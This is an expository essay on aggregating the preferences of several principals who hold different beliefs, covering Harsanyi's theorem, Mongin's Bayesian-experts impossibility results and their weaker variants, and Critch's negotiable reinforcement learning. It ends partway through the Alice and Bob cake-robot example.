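# Serving several principals who hold different beliefs: the Pareto principle, its impossibility results and the ways out

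## Acting for several people who share the same beliefs

Preference aggregation, a field between economics and philosophy, studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking of options. It matters to anyone who chooses on behalf of others, such as a trustee who invests for a family, a planner who decides where to build a hospital, or an AI system that takes instructions from more than one company. Whoever chooses is the agent, and the people, companies or states it acts for are its principals.

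An agent may have two principals who want different things. There are many ways to settle their differences, and most are open to dispute. One requirement seems to come before all of them: if both principals prefer option A to option B, the agent must not choose B. Economists call this the Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe it as the most basic concept for comparing social states.

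The Pareto principle is appealing because, where the principals agree, the agent needs no view about whose interests count for more. An agent that overrules them both is also not acting on the wishes of anyone it works for. Mongin (2015) attacks the principle in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, but grants that it looks "basic and unexceptionable" on a political reading, where whatever the citizens decide unanimously should go ahead. He finds it less secure than it looks even before probabilities are considered. People sometimes prefer what is bad for them, like the smoker who would be better off stopping, and a whole population can want a bridge without having thought about the trade it will redirect. So respecting shared preferences is not quite the same as doing people good, and some of the principle's appeal may come from the latter.

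### Acts, odds and utilities

Most choices have uncertain results, so the principle needs a way to describe uncertain options. An act is an option described by the outcome it yields in each possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, is an act with one outcome if it rains and a slightly more annoying one if it does not. Someone who maximises subjective expected utility gives every state a probability and every outcome a number, its utility, and values an act by multiplying and adding. For an act *f* with outcomes x₁, …, xₖ in states s₁, …, sₖ, the value is

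U(f) = p(s₁)·u(x₁) + … + p(sₖ)·u(xₖ).

The probabilities can come from two places. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) contrasts playing roulette with betting on a horse race. In roulette, the odds are part of the bet's description. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of the 1940s for that case, where the options are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities. They proved that a person whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions ranks them by expected utility. The most important condition is independence, which says that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both does not reverse the preference.

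A horse race comes with no such odds. In 1954, Leonard Savage took as options acts with no probabilities attached, and assumed only that a person's preferences among them satisfy seven axioms. From these he derived a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale. On this account, a person who bets consistently behaves as if they had probabilities in mind, and we can infer those probabilities from their choices. Economists call the roulette case "risk" and the horse race "uncertainty". The important difference for an agent with several principals is that everyone at the roulette table uses the same probabilities, while people at the racecourse typically each have their own.

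The Pareto principle itself has several forms, and they are not interchangeable:

- **Pareto indifference:** if every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every principal strictly prefers the first option to the second, so does the agent.
- **Strong Pareto:** Pareto indifference holds, and in addition, if no principal prefers the second option and at least one strictly prefers the first, the agent strictly prefers the first.

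If a change helps principal 1 and leaves principal 2 exactly as well off as before, the agent has to favour it under strong Pareto but may be indifferent to it under weak Pareto.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi asked what follows if the agent respects agreement among its principals and is also consistent in its own choices. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the answer for lotteries. Suppose that each of *n* principals ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the agent does so too, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery *p*,

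W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the agent's expected utility and U₁ to Uₙ are those of the principals. If strong Pareto holds, the weights can all be positive. So the agent has no freedom about the form of its objective. It must add up its principals' utilities, with some set of weights. Harsanyi later called the philosophical assumptions behind this "almost trivial", a remark that Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes while noting how much dispute there has been about what the result means.

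The proof begins with two lotteries between which both principals are indifferent. The agent must be indifferent too, so its valuation depends only on the principals' expected utilities, (U₁, U₂). Because expected utility is linear in probabilities, a fair coin toss between any two lotteries is worth exactly the midpoint of their values to each principal and to the agent. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted average. The agent's valuation is therefore linear along every straight line between achievable pairs (U₁, U₂), which makes it a weighted sum of U₁ and U₂ plus a constant. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) proves the general version. Its proof requires only that mixing lotteries makes the set of achievable utility combinations convex, meaning that the set contains every point between any two of its points.

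*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives an intuitive argument for why the agent must add up its principals' utilities. Compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives both principals something good and tails gives both something bad. In the second, heads gives the good thing to principal 1 and the bad thing to principal 2, and tails does the reverse. Each principal has an even chance of the good thing in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them. An agent that obeys the Pareto principle must then be indifferent too, even though the principals' outcomes always match in the first toss and always differ in the second. The gain from helping both principals must therefore equal the gain from helping the first alone plus the gain from helping the second alone.

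This version assumes that outcomes for different people can be combined freely. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof used the same assumption without stating it. Although the theorem is not in doubt, Coulhon and Mongin (1989) judged his first proof faulty and supplied another.

The signs the weights can take depend on which form of the Pareto principle the agent satisfies. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, because an agent that reverses its principals' shared ranking is still indifferent whenever they all are. De Meyer and Mongin show that if the agent must find an option at least as good whenever all the principals do, no weight needs to be negative, and that strong Pareto makes every weight positive. Weak Pareto can still allow a negative weight. If one of two principals is indifferent among all options, the two never share a strict preference, so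 weak Pareto never applies and the agent can do the opposite of whatever the other principal wants. De Meyer and Mongin rule this out with a condition of minimal agreement, which requires at least one pair of options that all the principals strictly rank in the same way.

The theorem also extends to principals who are unsure of their own tastes, though the weighted sum becomes more complicated. In Kurata and Nakamura's model, each principal has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only when all of them favour it. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had earlier shown that, under the Pareto principle, every utility function the agent uses is a weighted sum of functions taken one from each principal. That left the agent free to ignore most of the possible combinations. Kurata and Nakamura add a second rule, that the agent may judge one option at least as good as another only if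 at least one principal does. If there is a pair of outcomes that everybody ranks alike, the agent must then take account of every combination.

### A worked example, and what the theorem leaves open

Suppose the agent can back a project or take a safe option. All parties agree that the project succeeds with probability 0.6.

| | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Project succeeds (0.6) | 10 | 2 |
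| Project fails (0.4) | 0 | 4 |
| Expected utility of the project | 6 | 2.8 |
| Safe option | 5 | 5 |

Principal 1 prefers the project and principal 2 prefers the safe option, so no form of the Pareto principle settles which one the agent should choose. An agent that gives each principal a weight of 0.5 scores the project at 4.4 and the safe option at 5, so it chooses the safe option. An agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores the project at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 5.36, so it chooses the project. The choice switches when principal 1's weight passes 0.6875. Both agents satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. The Pareto principle can do little more here than rule out an option that both principals rank below the safe one, as they would a third option worth 4 to each for certain.

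So the theorem fixes the form of the objective but leaves the weights open. The weights also depend on the units of the utility scales, which are arbitrary. Principal 2's utilities of 2, 4 and 5 could be written as 20, 40 and 50 without changing the preferences they represent. But weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would then give the project 10.4 and the safe option 14, which flips the decision. Cutting the second weight to 0.02 restores the original choice. Saying that "principal 1 counts four times as much" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the two scales relative to each other. If two principals have identical utilities, the weights are not even unique, since any split of their combined weight gives the same ranking.

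Harsanyi wanted his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everybody's well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem's weights depend on the chosen utility functions. Classical utilitarianism gives everyone equal weight in every population, but Harsanyi's conditions do not guarantee equal weights. Mongin's 1994 paper answers part of this objection by proving a version of the theorem in which the same weights apply to all possible utility functions. Equal weights still require a separate assumption of symmetry between people.

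Sen's other objection concerns whether the utility numbers measure well-being. As Mongin and Pivato point out, if a utility function U describes someone's ranking of lotteries, so does its cube. U differs in having the expected-utility form, which reflects how the person gambles. Someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 to a sure $500 has shown a taste for risk, but the second $500 would not necessarily please them more than the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem leads to utilitarianism if utility increases linearly with well-being. If utility is instead, say, the square root of well-being, the theorem leads to a view that gives priority to the worse off, on which five units of well-being for each of two people is better than ten for one and none for the other. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) have since defended the utilitarian reading with an extra assumption that links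 the ranking of lotteries to a utilitarian ranking of riskless options.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons of well-being between people, as John Broome thought, or produces them, as Richard Jeffrey held. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that it does neither. This seems right, because the weights convert each person's scale into the agent's own, and the conversion does not show that one principal is better off than another. In practice, someone has to supply the weights for an agent with actual principals, whether by negotiation or by moral argument, because the principals' preferences do not determine them.

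### Before and after the outcome

Principals can agree about acts or about outcomes, and economists have a version of the Pareto principle for each. The ex ante Pareto principle requires the agent to prefer one act to another if every principal does, each judging by their own beliefs before the outcome is known. The ex post Pareto principle requires this only when the choice is between outcomes that are certain. In the example, both principals prefer the safe outcome to a failed project (5 against 0 for one, 5 against 4 for the other), so even the ex post principle requires the agent to prefer it too. The ex ante principle includes the ex post one, since a certain outcome is an act that yields the same thing in every state.

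When everyone uses the same probabilities, an agent that adds up utilities gets the same result whether it combines them before or after taking expectations. It can work out each principal's expected utility and then combine them, which gave 5.36 for the project under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Or it can first combine the principals' utilities within each outcome, getting 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 for success and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for failure, and then take the expectation, which gives 0.6 × 8.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 5.36. The results match because both principals' utilities for success are multiplied by the same probability, 0.6, and those for failure by 0.4.

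An agent that cares about equality can violate the ex ante Pareto principle even when everyone agrees on the odds. Mongin and Pivato give a case with two equally likely states. One act gives a utility of 9 to one person and 81 to the other, and the state determines who gets which. A second act does the same with 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 from the first act and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But an agent that scores each outcome by adding the square roots of the two utilities, rather than the utilities themselves, gets 12 for the first act and 13 for the second in either state, so it chooses the second. There is a real dispute about whether fairness justifies this choice, but it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the states.

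Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs, which is easy to miss because the assumption is part of the definition of a lottery. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that if all the individuals face the same lotteries, they already agree on every probability and can differ only in what they want. They find this restrictive because much real disagreement is about what will happen. Everyone wants peace and prosperity, for example, but people differ over how to get there. Suppose principal 2 thinks the project has a 0.3 chance of success while principal 1 still thinks it has a 0.6 chance. The agent can still compute two expected utilities and add them, but it can no longer factor a common probability out of the sum. Mongin's 1995 theorem, which Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, count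 as his most celebrated result in this field, rules out any general solution other than dictatorship.

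## Why no expected-utility agent can respect every agreement when beliefs differ

At a 0.3 chance of success, the project in the worked example is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 to principal 2. It is still worth 6 to principal 1, who puts the chance at 0.6, so an agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values it at 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 5.48. The agent values success at 8.4 and failure at 0.8, so it needs a success probability of about 0.62 to reach 5.48. That is odd, because it is higher than either principal's probability, but it is not a contradiction by itself. A second project succeeds in exactly the same circumstances, but its success is worth 1 more than failure to principal 1 and 4 more to principal 2. For this project the agent needs a success probability of 0.45, which contradicts the 0.62 it needs for the first.

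An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each event one probability, whatever depends on that event. But an agent that adds up its principals' expected utilities has to give the same event different probabilities when different things are at stake. The Pareto principle requires the agent to add them up. So if two principals differ in both beliefs and values, an expected-utility maximiser can respect every agreement between them only by following one of them alone.

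### A proof with two outcomes

Suppose principal 1 gives an event E a probability of 0.9 and principal 2 gives it 0.1. The agent maximises expected utility using its own probability p₀(E) and respects every preference its principals share.

The first step is to show that the agent's value for any act *f* must have the form

W(f) = w₁U₁(f) + w₂U₂(f) + b,

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' expected utilities, each computed with that principal's own probabilities. This is Harsanyi's conclusion again, and his coin-toss argument nearly carries over. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, adapts it to acts by letting the outcome in each state be a lottery, a device that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. Tossing a coin between two acts then means tossing it in every state, and each principal values the result at the midpoint. The principals' probabilities do not have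 to match for this to work.

If an act yields the same outcome in every state, nobody's probabilities affect its value. The agent's utility for each outcome is therefore the same weighted sum of the principals' utilities. If getting outcome c rather than c′ raises principal 1's utility by d₁ and principal 2's by d₂, it raises the agent's by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂.

Finally, take the act that yields c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't. Compared with c′ for certain, this act is worth p₁(E)d₁ more to principal 1 and p₂(E)d₂ more to principal 2. By the first step it must be worth w₁p₁(E)d₁ + w₂p₂(E)d₂ more to the agent. But the agent also maximises expected utility, so the act must be worth p₀(E) times the agent's own gain from c. Putting the two together,

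p₀(E) = [w₁p₁(E)d₁ + w₂p₂(E)d₂] / [w₁d₁ + w₂d₂].

With more principals, the sums have more terms. The right-hand side is an average of the principals' beliefs, in which each belief counts in proportion to the principal's weight times what that principal has at stake. If the principals have equal weights, the average is as follows.

| Gain to principal 1 from c | Gain to principal 2 from c | Probability of E the agent needs |
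|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.3 |

No single number works, and the last one is not a probability. The problem is worse if the gains are 1 and −1, because the agent is then indifferent between c and c′, so it must also be indifferent between "c if E, c′ otherwise" and the reverse. But both principals prefer the first bet, since principal 1 wants c and expects E, while principal 2 wants c′ and expects E not to happen.

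The rows with a zero seem hardest to dismiss, because only one principal has anything at stake in them. Suppose principal 1 wants the agent to put their own savings into a venture that gains 1 if E happens and loses 2 if it doesn't. Principal 1 gives E a probability of 0.9, and so expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. An agent that takes the midpoint of the two principals' probabilities, 0.5, expects −0.5 and refuses. Principal 2 is indifferent. If the venture also gave principal 2 a tiny guaranteed benefit, both principals would strictly prefer it and the agent would still refuse, which would violate even weak Pareto.

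The general case takes only a line more. Rearranging the formula gives

w₁[p₀(E) − p₁(E)]d₁ + w₂[p₀(E) − p₂(E)]d₂ = 0,

and this has to hold for every pair of outcomes. If the ratio of d₁ to d₂ is not always the same, two pairs of outcomes with different ratios give two independent equations, and these hold together only if w₁[p₀(E) − p₁(E)] and w₂[p₀(E) − p₂(E)] are both zero. So each principal either has a weight of zero or agrees with the agent about E. Since the two principals disagree about E, at least one of them has a weight of zero.

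This argument does not depend on how much the principals disagree, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same conclusion as 0.9 and 0.1. In practice, a gap of two percentage points is mostly harmless when the principals' interests point the same way, because the probability the agent needs then stays between 0.49 and 0.51. It is not harmless when their interests are nearly opposed, because that probability can then fall far outside this range. With equal weights, and gains of 11 for the first principal and −10 for the second, the agent needs a probability of 0.71.

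Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, give an example of the clash in a single choice. Principal 1 gives E a probability of 0.85 and principal 2 gives it 0.15. Outcome x is worth 1 to principal 1 and −5 to principal 2, outcome y is worth −5 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, and outcome z is worth 0 to both. The act that yields x if E happens and y otherwise has an expected value of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 for principal 1, and by symmetry 0.1 for principal 2, so both prefer it to z.

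But x and y each have a total utility of −4. An agent that weights the principals equally does worse with the act than with z whatever happens, so it would not choose the act at any probability. The same is true of any agent that gives principal 1 between one sixth and five sixths of the total weight. Even an agent that adopts principal 1's beliefs must give principal 1 about 97.6% of the weight before it chooses the act both principals prefer, and other choices would raise that figure to 100%.

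### The theorems and their conditions

Economists and statisticians reached this result in stages. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked for a general procedure by which a group could form beliefs and values and then maximise expected utility. They imposed three conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
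- If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The choices that result are always Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative is better for some members and worse for none, each judging by their own beliefs.

They proved that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet all three conditions. This is because, in the formula above, the probability the agent needs depends on what the principals stand to gain, but the first condition does not let the agent take gains into account when it forms its beliefs.

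Later work showed that letting the agent's beliefs depend on its principals' values does not avoid the problem. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish in 1989, and then Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, took one group of people with fixed beliefs and utilities and asked whether any expected-utility preferences would respect what those people agree on, however the agent arrived at them. Mongin's 1993 working paper of the same title calls this a "single profile exercise". Separate averaging is now derived rather than assumed, because when there is a minimum of agreement among the principals, any solution must have probabilities that are a weighted sum of theirs and utilities that are a weighted sum of theirs. Together, these two requirements usually rule out an acceptable solution.

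Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved the result for two people. Mongin proved it for any number, in Savage's setting, where outcomes need not be lotteries. For two principals who have different probabilities, and whose utility functions are neither equivalent nor exact opposites, the answer depends on the form of the Pareto principle:

| Form of the principle | Expected-utility agents that satisfy it |
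|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | An agent with one principal's probabilities and either the same principal's utilities or their exact reverse |
| Weak Pareto | An agent with one principal's probabilities and utilities |
| Strong Pareto | None |

Strong Pareto excludes even a dictatorship, because it requires every weight to be positive and the proof makes one of them zero. If the agent copies principal 1, it will be indifferent between some pairs of acts where principal 2 has a preference. Strong Pareto requires the agent to share principal 2's preference in those cases. An agent that followed principal 1 and used principal 2's preferences only to break ties would satisfy strong Pareto, but it would not be maximising expected utility, because assigning a single number to each act cannot represent a ranking with that kind of tie-breaker.

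With three or more principals, dictatorship over beliefs and dictatorship over values can come apart. Mongin calls someone a probability dictator if the agent's probabilities are that person's, and a utility dictator if the agent's utilities are that person's, apart from the choice of zero and unit. An overall dictator is both. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gives a separate condition for each:

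- There is a probability dictator if the principals' utility functions are affinely independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. An equivalent condition is that for each principal there are two lotteries that this principal ranks strictly while all the others are indifferent.
- There is a utility dictator if the principals' probabilities are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many states as principals. If the agent satisfies only Pareto indifference, its utilities may be the reverse of the dictator's.

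The word "dictator" can mislead here, because the agent can sometimes serve more than one principal. Suppose three principals have affinely independent utilities, and the first two share the same beliefs while the third does not. The agent can then adopt the shared beliefs and weight the first two principals' utilities as it chooses. Both of them are probability dictators and neither is a utility dictator, but the agent must ignore the third principal. Now suppose instead that the first two want the same things, the third wants something else, and the beliefs of all three are linearly independent. The agent can then average the beliefs of the first two, but it must again ignore the third. So the agent can serve a faction that agrees on beliefs or a faction that agrees on values. If utilities are affinely independent and no two principals have the same beliefs, the agent can serve only one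 principal.

Baccelli and Pivato point out that the theorem also calls into question economists' routine use of the ex ante Pareto principle to judge institutions such as financial markets. People often trade in such markets because they disagree about what will happen.

### When the conflict disappears

The formula also shows that the principals can all keep a positive weight when they hold the same beliefs. The average of those beliefs is then the same whatever the stakes, and Harsanyi's theorem applies. It is enough for the principals to agree on the probabilities of the events on which the agent's options depend.

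The conflict also disappears if the principals' utilities are proportional. If principal 1 always has three times as much at stake as principal 2, the agent needs a probability of 0.7 for every pair of outcomes, which it can hold consistently. This happens when people want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. The conflict can also disappear when their interests are exactly opposed. Suppose principal 1 gives E a probability of 0.6, principal 2 gives it 0.5, every gain to one is an equal loss to the other, and principal 1 has twice the weight. The agent then needs a probability of (2 × 0.6 − 0.5) / (2 − 1) = 0.7, so it sides with principal 1 and holds a more extreme belief than principal 1 does. This satisfies strong Pareto, although it is hard to see why anyone would want such an agent.

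With three or more principals there are also solutions that depend on coincidence. Mongin's 1995 paper contains an example, and a simpler one is easy to build. Let there be two states, E and not-E, and let three principals give E probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose the third principal's gain from any change is always the sum of the other two's gains. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, the probability the agent needs is

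[0.3d₁ + 2 × 0.4d₂ + 0.7(d₁ + d₂)] / [d₁ + 2d₂ + (d₁ + d₂)] = (d₁ + 1.5d₂) / (2d₁ + 3d₂) = 0.5,

whatever d₁ and d₂ are. Nobody is a dictator of any kind and everyone has a positive weight. But once the agent settles on 0.5, the weights have to be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so nobody can choose them on grounds of fairness. And if the third principal comes to care about anything that the first two don't, the solution is gone. It would be rash to count on such a coincidence among real principals.

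The proof also makes the more technical assumption that the agent has preferences over a very rich set of acts. In the version above, the richness comes from lotteries. In Savage's setting, it comes from an axiom that lets people split events into ever smaller parts, and Mongin needed a special construction based on that axiom to derive the weighted sum. An agent that faced only one kind of bet could pick whatever probability suited that bet and never have to overrule an agreement among its principals. So although the theorem shows that no choice of probabilities and weights rules out having to do this, it does not predict how often a real agent will have to.

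The proof for weak Pareto also uses the condition of minimal agreement, but Mongin shows that affine independence of the utilities implies this condition. When utilities are affinely independent, each principal has a pair of lotteries such that they strictly prefer one to the other and everyone else is indifferent. Every principal therefore strictly prefers an equal mixture of the better lotteries from all the pairs to an equal mixture of the worse ones.

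The proof also assumes that an outcome is worth the same to a person in every state. The contradiction disappears if the agent may use a state-dependent utility, but this solution is limited if the agent's probabilities must still be meaningful. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) allowed utilities to vary with the state while keeping them identifiable, and still found very restrictive conditions for a compromise between two people.

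### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Perhaps expected utility is the wrong standard for the agent. Many people avoid bets with unknown odds in ways that no single probability can explain, and economists have built models of this caution. In one model, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility among them. Such an agent does not have to assign E a single probability, so it might seem better able to respect every agreement.

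*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) proves an impossibility result for a wide class of preferences that includes this model and several others. The principals and the agent must rank all acts consistently and satisfy the independence condition where probabilities are known. They must also respect statewise dominance, which means preferring an act whose outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Zuber also assumes that, for each principal, there are two outcomes that the principal ranks differently but between which all the others are indifferent. Under these conditions, an agent can satisfy strong Pareto only if every principal maximises expected utility and all of them have the same beliefs.

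An act can be written as a grid of utilities, with a row for each principal and a column for each state. By the Pareto principle, the agent's evaluation of the grid depends only on how good the act is for each principal, which gives one number per row. By statewise dominance, it depends only on how good the outcome in each state is for the agent, which gives one number per column. Zuber uses Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Mongin's insight that an evaluation meeting both requirements must be a sum over the cells. The number in each cell then has a multiplier. Within a row, the multipliers must be proportional to that principal's probabilities for the states. Within a column, they must be the principals' weights times the agent's probability for that state. Both can be true only if every principal has the same probabilities as the agent.

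Moving away from expected utility makes the problem worse. Principals with identical beliefs pose no problem if they all maximise expected utility, but the impossibility returns if even one of them is cautious about unknown odds. Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud had found this in 2008 for a smaller class of preferences. Mongin and Pivato independently reached much the same conclusion as Zuber in 2015, in a framework that covers more than choice under uncertainty but needs extra structural assumptions. Under weak Pareto, dictatorship remains possible in Zuber's setting too.

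One can go further and let the agent decline to rank some pairs of acts, or even rank them intransitively. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, covers agents and principals with both freedoms. Each of them attaches to every probability distribution *p* a number c(p), which is zero for the distributions they find most plausible and grows as the distribution becomes less plausible. They judge act *f* at least as good as act *g* only if, for every *p*,

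(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

An implausible distribution can thus still count against *f*, but only if it makes *f* look bad enough to outweigh c(p). Suppose again that each principal has a pair of outcomes that matters to no one else. Nakamura proves that an agent who obeys the Pareto principle must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and must satisfy

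c₀(p) ≥ wᵢcᵢ(p) for every principal i and every distribution p.

The agent must find at least one distribution p most plausible, so that c₀(p) = 0. Every principal with a positive weight must also find p most plausible, so that cᵢ(p) = 0. So unless all the principals share a most plausible distribution, the agent must ignore at least one of them. If principal 1 finds 0.50 the most plausible probability of E and principal 2 finds 0.51, one of them gets no weight, even if both consider every probability from 0 to 1 plausible to some degree.

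This condition is only necessary, and Nakamura gives an example of an agent that meets it and still violates the Pareto principle. His proof assumes less than the full Pareto principle, only that the agent respects agreement about outcomes that are certain and follows each principal on acts that affect that principal alone (the rows with a zero in the table above). So the impossibility does not rest only on cases like Billot and Qu's, where two people with opposed interests each expect to win at the other's expense. An objection to the Pareto principle based only on those cases does not address acts that affect a single principal.

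Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a related rule for principals who withhold judgment. If no principal considers one act at least as good as another, the agent must not consider it so either. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both take seriously any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 for the first state. At 0.8 Ann expects 10 from the reform, and at 0.2 Bob expects 10, so neither can affirm that the status quo is at least as good. By the rule, the agent can't affirm it either. But the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so an agent that weights Ann and Bob equally must prefer the status quo whatever its beliefs. This conflict arises even though Ann and Bob have the same set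 of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this rule the agent can give positive weight to several principals with differing tastes only if each has a single probability distribution and all have the same one.

### Which premise to give up

According to Mongin in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, most writers respond by keeping the agent an expected-utility maximiser and dropping the Pareto principle. He also rejects the principle as it stands, but he thinks their usual argument is incomplete, and he considers restricting the principle before abandoning it altogether. Even if the principals are rational in Savage's sense, it doesn't follow that whoever acts for them must be, so that requirement needs its own argument. The argument is easier to make for some agents than for others. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers an insurer who consults a panel of experts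 before launching a new policy. The insurer is a person choosing under uncertainty, just as the experts would be, so it seems natural to hold them all to the same standard. It is less obvious that the standard applies to an agent that only carries out its principals' joint instructions.

One could also try to remove the disagreement itself. Billot and Qu propose that people deliberate, each repeatedly adjusting their opinions toward those of others they trust, until they reach a consensus. But an agent that has to act before then, or whose principals never converge, still has to give something up. There are four main candidates:

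- The agent has a single probability for each event. Without this premise, it can maximise the weighted sum of its principals' expected utilities, each computed with that principal's own beliefs, and so respect everything they agree on.
- The Pareto principle applies to every agreement about acts. Gilboa and colleagues restrict it to agreements that do not rest on contradictory beliefs, which leaves an expected-utility agent free to average beliefs and utilities separately.
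- Agreement about acts binds the agent at all. If only agreement about outcomes does, as under the ex post Pareto principle, the agent can combine its principals' utilities and then apply one set of probabilities of its own.
- The agent must be able to rank any two acts. If it need not, it can approve an act only when the act does better on every belief it takes seriously. By Nakamura's theorem this is not enough by itself unless the principals share a most plausible distribution, so when they don't, the agent must also respect fewer of their agreements.

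## First view: honour every agreement and let accurate prediction shift the weights

The first way out is to give up the premise that the agent has one probability for each event. In the case of principal 1's savings, the agent then invests, because principal 1's expected gain of 0.7 is still positive after being multiplied by any positive weight. The agent needs no opinion of its own about the venture's chances.

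That covers a single choice, but most agents choose many times and learn things in between, and principals with different beliefs expect them to learn different things. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if no other policy is better for both principals than the agent's, the agent must shift weight toward the wishes of whichever principal better predicted its observations. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the result for a wider audience. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a shorter proof and tries the result out in a small simulated grid world.

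Critch had powerful AI systems in mind. If two nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned system should do, each may build its own, and the race leaves both less time to make their systems safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch then worked, observed in *New paper* (2017) that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make AI safe. It hoped that a formal way to settle such disagreements would make cooperation look better than racing. The mathematics also applies to a couple who share a domestic robot, or to the partners in a joint venture.

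### One policy, two pictures of the world

Before the agent starts work, its two principals choose its policy. Each principal models the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The world starts in a hidden state. At each step, the agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then takes an action. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The process ends after a set number of steps, and each principal's utility depends on the whole sequence of states, not just the final one.

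The two pictures must have the same actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else can differ, including the principals' beliefs about how the world works and how reliable the agent's sensors are, what they value, and even their lists of hidden states. For example, one principal may explain a market by investors' moods and the other by interest rates.

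The policy has a full memory, so its next action can depend on everything the agent has observed and done. It may also randomise.

Critch assumes that both principals know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to change their mind after learning what the other thinks. This is a strong assumption, and in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Critch discussed why common knowledge of a disagreement is unrealistic among humans. The assumption matters because a principal who expects to learn from the other would not want to bet against them.

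### A cake of disputed colour

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half a cake is worth 20, and no cake is worth 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will see a red cake and a 10% chance that it will see a green one. Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

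One policy gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, so she values this policy at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also values it at 27, because he is 90% sure of green. Sharing the cake regardless of colour is worth only 20 to each, so both prefer the policy that depends on colour.

A robot that puts fixed weights on its principals' utilities once it has seen the cake cannot follow this policy. Suppose it gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. By then everyone agrees on what each action will lead to, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so whatever the colour, Alice gets the whole cake if r is more than 2/3, Bob gets it if r is less than 1/3, and they share it if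 r is in between.

With a fixed weight, the robot can let the colour decide only when two options tie. At r = 1/3, sharing and giving Bob everything both score 20, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Alice then never gets more than half the cake and can't expect more than 20. The same is true of Bob at r = 2/3, so no fixed weight gives both of them an expected 27.

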